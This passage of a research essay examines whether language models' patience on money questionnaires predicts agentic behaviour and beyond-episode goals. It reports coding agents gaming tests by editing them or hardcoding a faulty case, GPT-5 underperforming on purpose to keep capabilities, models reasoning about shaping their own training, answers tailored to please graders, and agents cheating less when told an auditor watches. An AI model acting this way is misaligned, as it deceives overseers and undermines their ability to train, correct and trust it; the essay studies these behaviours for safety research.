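### Do the answers predict what a model does?

In people, discount rates are somewhat related to behaviour. The heroin users in Kirby's study discounted more steeply than the controls, and criminologists link crime to a preference for immediate rewards. But Tannira and Bettencourt list the weak relationship between measured discount rates and behaviour outside the laboratory among the field's open problems.

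The closest study of language models is Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). They tested whether ideas from criminology, including low self-control, help explain reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They gave seven models Kirby's questionnaire, and all seven were more patient than Kirby's controls, with median discount rates (k) between 0.0003 and 0.006 per day.

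The models then worked as coding agents on 20 small tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one function had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A solution that followed the specification therefore failed one test. Ozer and Nti counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty test.

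They also repeated the questionnaire after telling the models that they were under pressure. In a new conversation, this raised k by a factor of 2.8 on average, and four models accounted for most of the effect. The table compares each model's change in k with how often it cheated.

| Model | Did pressure raise k? | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 0% |
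| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | No | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 100% |

Patience and cheating show no visible relationship. Claude Opus 5.5 became less patient under pressure and never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed as patient as before and cheated in most attempts. All seven models were patient at baseline, but their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so baseline patience didn't prevent cheating.

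This is only an indirect test, because the coding tasks didn't involve waiting, and cheating improved an agent's result without making it come sooner. The cheating also depended on unclear instructions. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, no model cheated in 280 further attempts.

The study also found that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the real tasks. If a model's answers about shortcuts don't predict whether it takes them, we should be cautious about using its answers about money to predict its plans as an agent.

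The discount rates were also unstable. When the pressure sentence came as a follow-up to a first set of answers, k rose by a factor of 12.6 instead of 2.8. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

An experiment with agents that did have to wait supports the same conclusion. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or two if they wait. At each simulated minute, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided whether to eat for one point or keep waiting until the end for two. They waited in 76% of 19,200 runs.

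But their patience depended heavily on the character the prompt gave them. Agents told they were children had 66 times the odds of eating in any given minute as agents told they were adults. Without the instructions about age and cravings, nearly every agent waited. The model's patience guides what its agents do here, as the premise requires, but a line in the prompt can override it.

### Patience without a goal

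The case for connecting low discounting with distant outcomes is that a lower discount rate leaves those outcomes with more of their value. The table shows how much value an outcome keeps under the hyperbolic formula.

| Discount rate, k per day | One week | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003, the most patient model in Ozer and Nti's study | 99.8% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.0016, Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 99% | 63% | 15% |
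| 0.013, Kirby's human controls | 92% | 17% | 2% |

At a k of 0.0016, an outcome in ten years has to be about seven times as valuable as one today to matter as much, compared with nearly 50 times at the human rate. These figures are rough at best, because they extend the formula to 20 times the longest delay in Kirby's questionnaire.

This difference could matter if a model already had a long-term goal. Suppose it could achieve that goal by behaving well for two years, until its developers stopped watching. After that delay, the goal would keep 46% of its value at a k of 0.0016 but under 10% at the human rate, so the more patient model would have a stronger reason to wait.

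But if an episode lasts an hour, tomorrow is beyond it just as much as ten years from now. A chooser with the human discount rate gives an outcome next week 92% of its full weight. So models that care about outcomes beyond the episode don't need to become more patient for those outcomes to count.

Discounting can't make a model care about an outcome it wouldn't value even if it happened now. It only scales the value the outcome would have without the delay, and if that value is zero, it stays zero at any discount rate. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its reply to be honest and doesn't care what happens as a result. Such a model might patiently choose $130 in five years for a user and still have no goal that lasts beyond the reply.

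Goals can also come from the prompt. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the safety organisation Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Apollo also found that goals in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, significantly influenced GPT-5's deceptive behaviour. An agent may therefore pursue a distant goal because someone told it to, with no change in its discount rate.

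### What training on long tasks would reward

The trend may continue because developers want agents that can finish longer jobs. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces than it used for the previous version. Long jobs often require work whose benefits come later, such as writing tests before adding features, so training might strengthen a general tendency to prioritize later results. Training episodes will probably also get longer as tasks do, which would extend the period that training directly rewards.

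However, it is unclear whether models are becoming more patient at all. The finding that more capable models discount hyperbolically describes the shape of their discount curve, not how patient they are. In the investment test, models strongly defaulted to later payments when waiting paid at least 18.5% a year. There are also few comparisons of older and newer models on the same questions.

Training on long tasks also rewards finishing them, which is different from caring about what happens afterwards. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained its earlier GLM-4.5 agents partly by outcome supervision, which scores the result of an attempt. Under such training, an agent that wants its software to work next year scores no higher than one that only wants to pass today's checks, unless caring about next year improves the work. The first agent may score lower if it spends effort on future reliability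 that today's checks don't measure.

A longer task also doesn't always mean a longer episode. An agent may complete in an afternoon what would take a person a month, so task lengths in human time can overstate the length of the episode. Z.ai also splits the records of long attempts into shorter segments for training. The episode could be much shorter than the task if the algorithm scored each segment separately, but it would cover the whole attempt if every segment received the attempt's overall score.

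Reinforcement learning may instead encourage models to think about how they will be scored. Apollo Research reports that such reasoning increased across many environments during capabilities-focused training of OpenAI's o3 and newer models. By the end of training, OpenAI sometimes found the reasoning so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model that aims for a high score on its current attempt has a goal horizon of one episode, even if the task is long and the model gives patient answers to questions about money.

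Some training would favour distant goals more directly. Carlsmith imagines developers who want a model to maximise a company's long-term profit and reward it now for decisions they expect to raise profit years later. If they judge those decisions well, the model may score best by actually pursuing long-term profit. The resulting goal would extend far beyond the episode. Developers could create such a goal on purpose without making the model more patient on Kirby's questionnaire.

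Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test whether training on long tasks strengthens or removes a model's willingness to give up reward now for an outcome after the episode.

### Models that reason about their own training

Some recent observations bear on beyond-episode goals much more directly than choices about money do. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Apollo researchers Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later versions of itself. For example, it considers that training might reinforce a harmful action and make similar ones more likely, and it factors this into its decision. The researchers weren't trying to produce this reasoning,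 which appeared in ordinary behavioural tests that didn't mention training or future models.

The observation shows that a current model can, unprompted, consider what happens after an episode ends and treat it as a reason for acting. A model would need this ability to protect its goals by behaving well in training. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect harmful ones.

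This reasoning doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has a lasting goal, because it is occasional and a model that only avoids harmful actions would often make the same choice without it. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about scores during reinforcement learning. If so, it began as a way to get reward within the episode and may not have involved patience.

OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes similar reasoning during training itself. In some examples, the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce. In others, it considered this possibility but went ahead anyway.

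The most informative examples are outputs that request a negative reward for an attempt, or request that the output be left out of training. Most behaviour that protects future versions of a model also earns a good score now, so its motive is hard to identify. A request for a bad score instead offers to give up reward within the episode for something after it. Carlsmith would use this trade to detect a beyond-episode goal, though the model loses no reward unless someone grants the request.

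An answer that pleases the grader would be harder to interpret. A model in training might believe one answer but give another that it expects to score well, reasoning that a low score could make it less honest. It may be trying to preserve its honesty, but a model that cared only about its score would give the same answer.

No published study seems to have checked whether models with lower discount rates reason this way more often. If a study found that they do, across many models and with general capability held constant, choices about money would become a more credible warning sign. For now, the reasoning itself is better to monitor than those choices.

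### Two readings of greater consistency

Newer models' choices about money are more consistent, which could make the models either easier to control or more capable of pursuing distant ends.

A consistent model is easier to predict. If developers know that it switches at an interest rate of 5%, they can work out its answers to untested offers, and they will notice if further training moves the rate. An inconsistent model may pass a test because of the order of the options and then fail in use. A consistent model is also easier to correct. Once Ozer and Nti stated which instruction took priority, the agents left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict in 279 of 280 attempts.

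But an agent also needs consistency to complete a long project. An agent whose preferences reverse as a reward gets closer will abandon its earlier plans. Copies of a consistent agent in separate conversations could work towards the same goal without communicating. If its developers wanted to change that goal, the agent might consistently resist the change.

The right reading depends on what a model is consistent about. A simple rule can produce consistent answers about money, so it would be more revealing to know whether a model behaves the same way when its context suggests it is not being monitored.

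Ozer and Nti tested something close to this by telling some of the coding agents that a human auditor would review every change. Kimi K3 cheated in 95% of attempts without the notice and 43% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's barely changed. A model with a hidden long-term aim might well behave better when observed, but so might one that took the notice as a hint about which instruction mattered more. The second explanation is more likely for Kimi, because it clearly explained the conflict to the user in 84% of the attempts in which it cheated.
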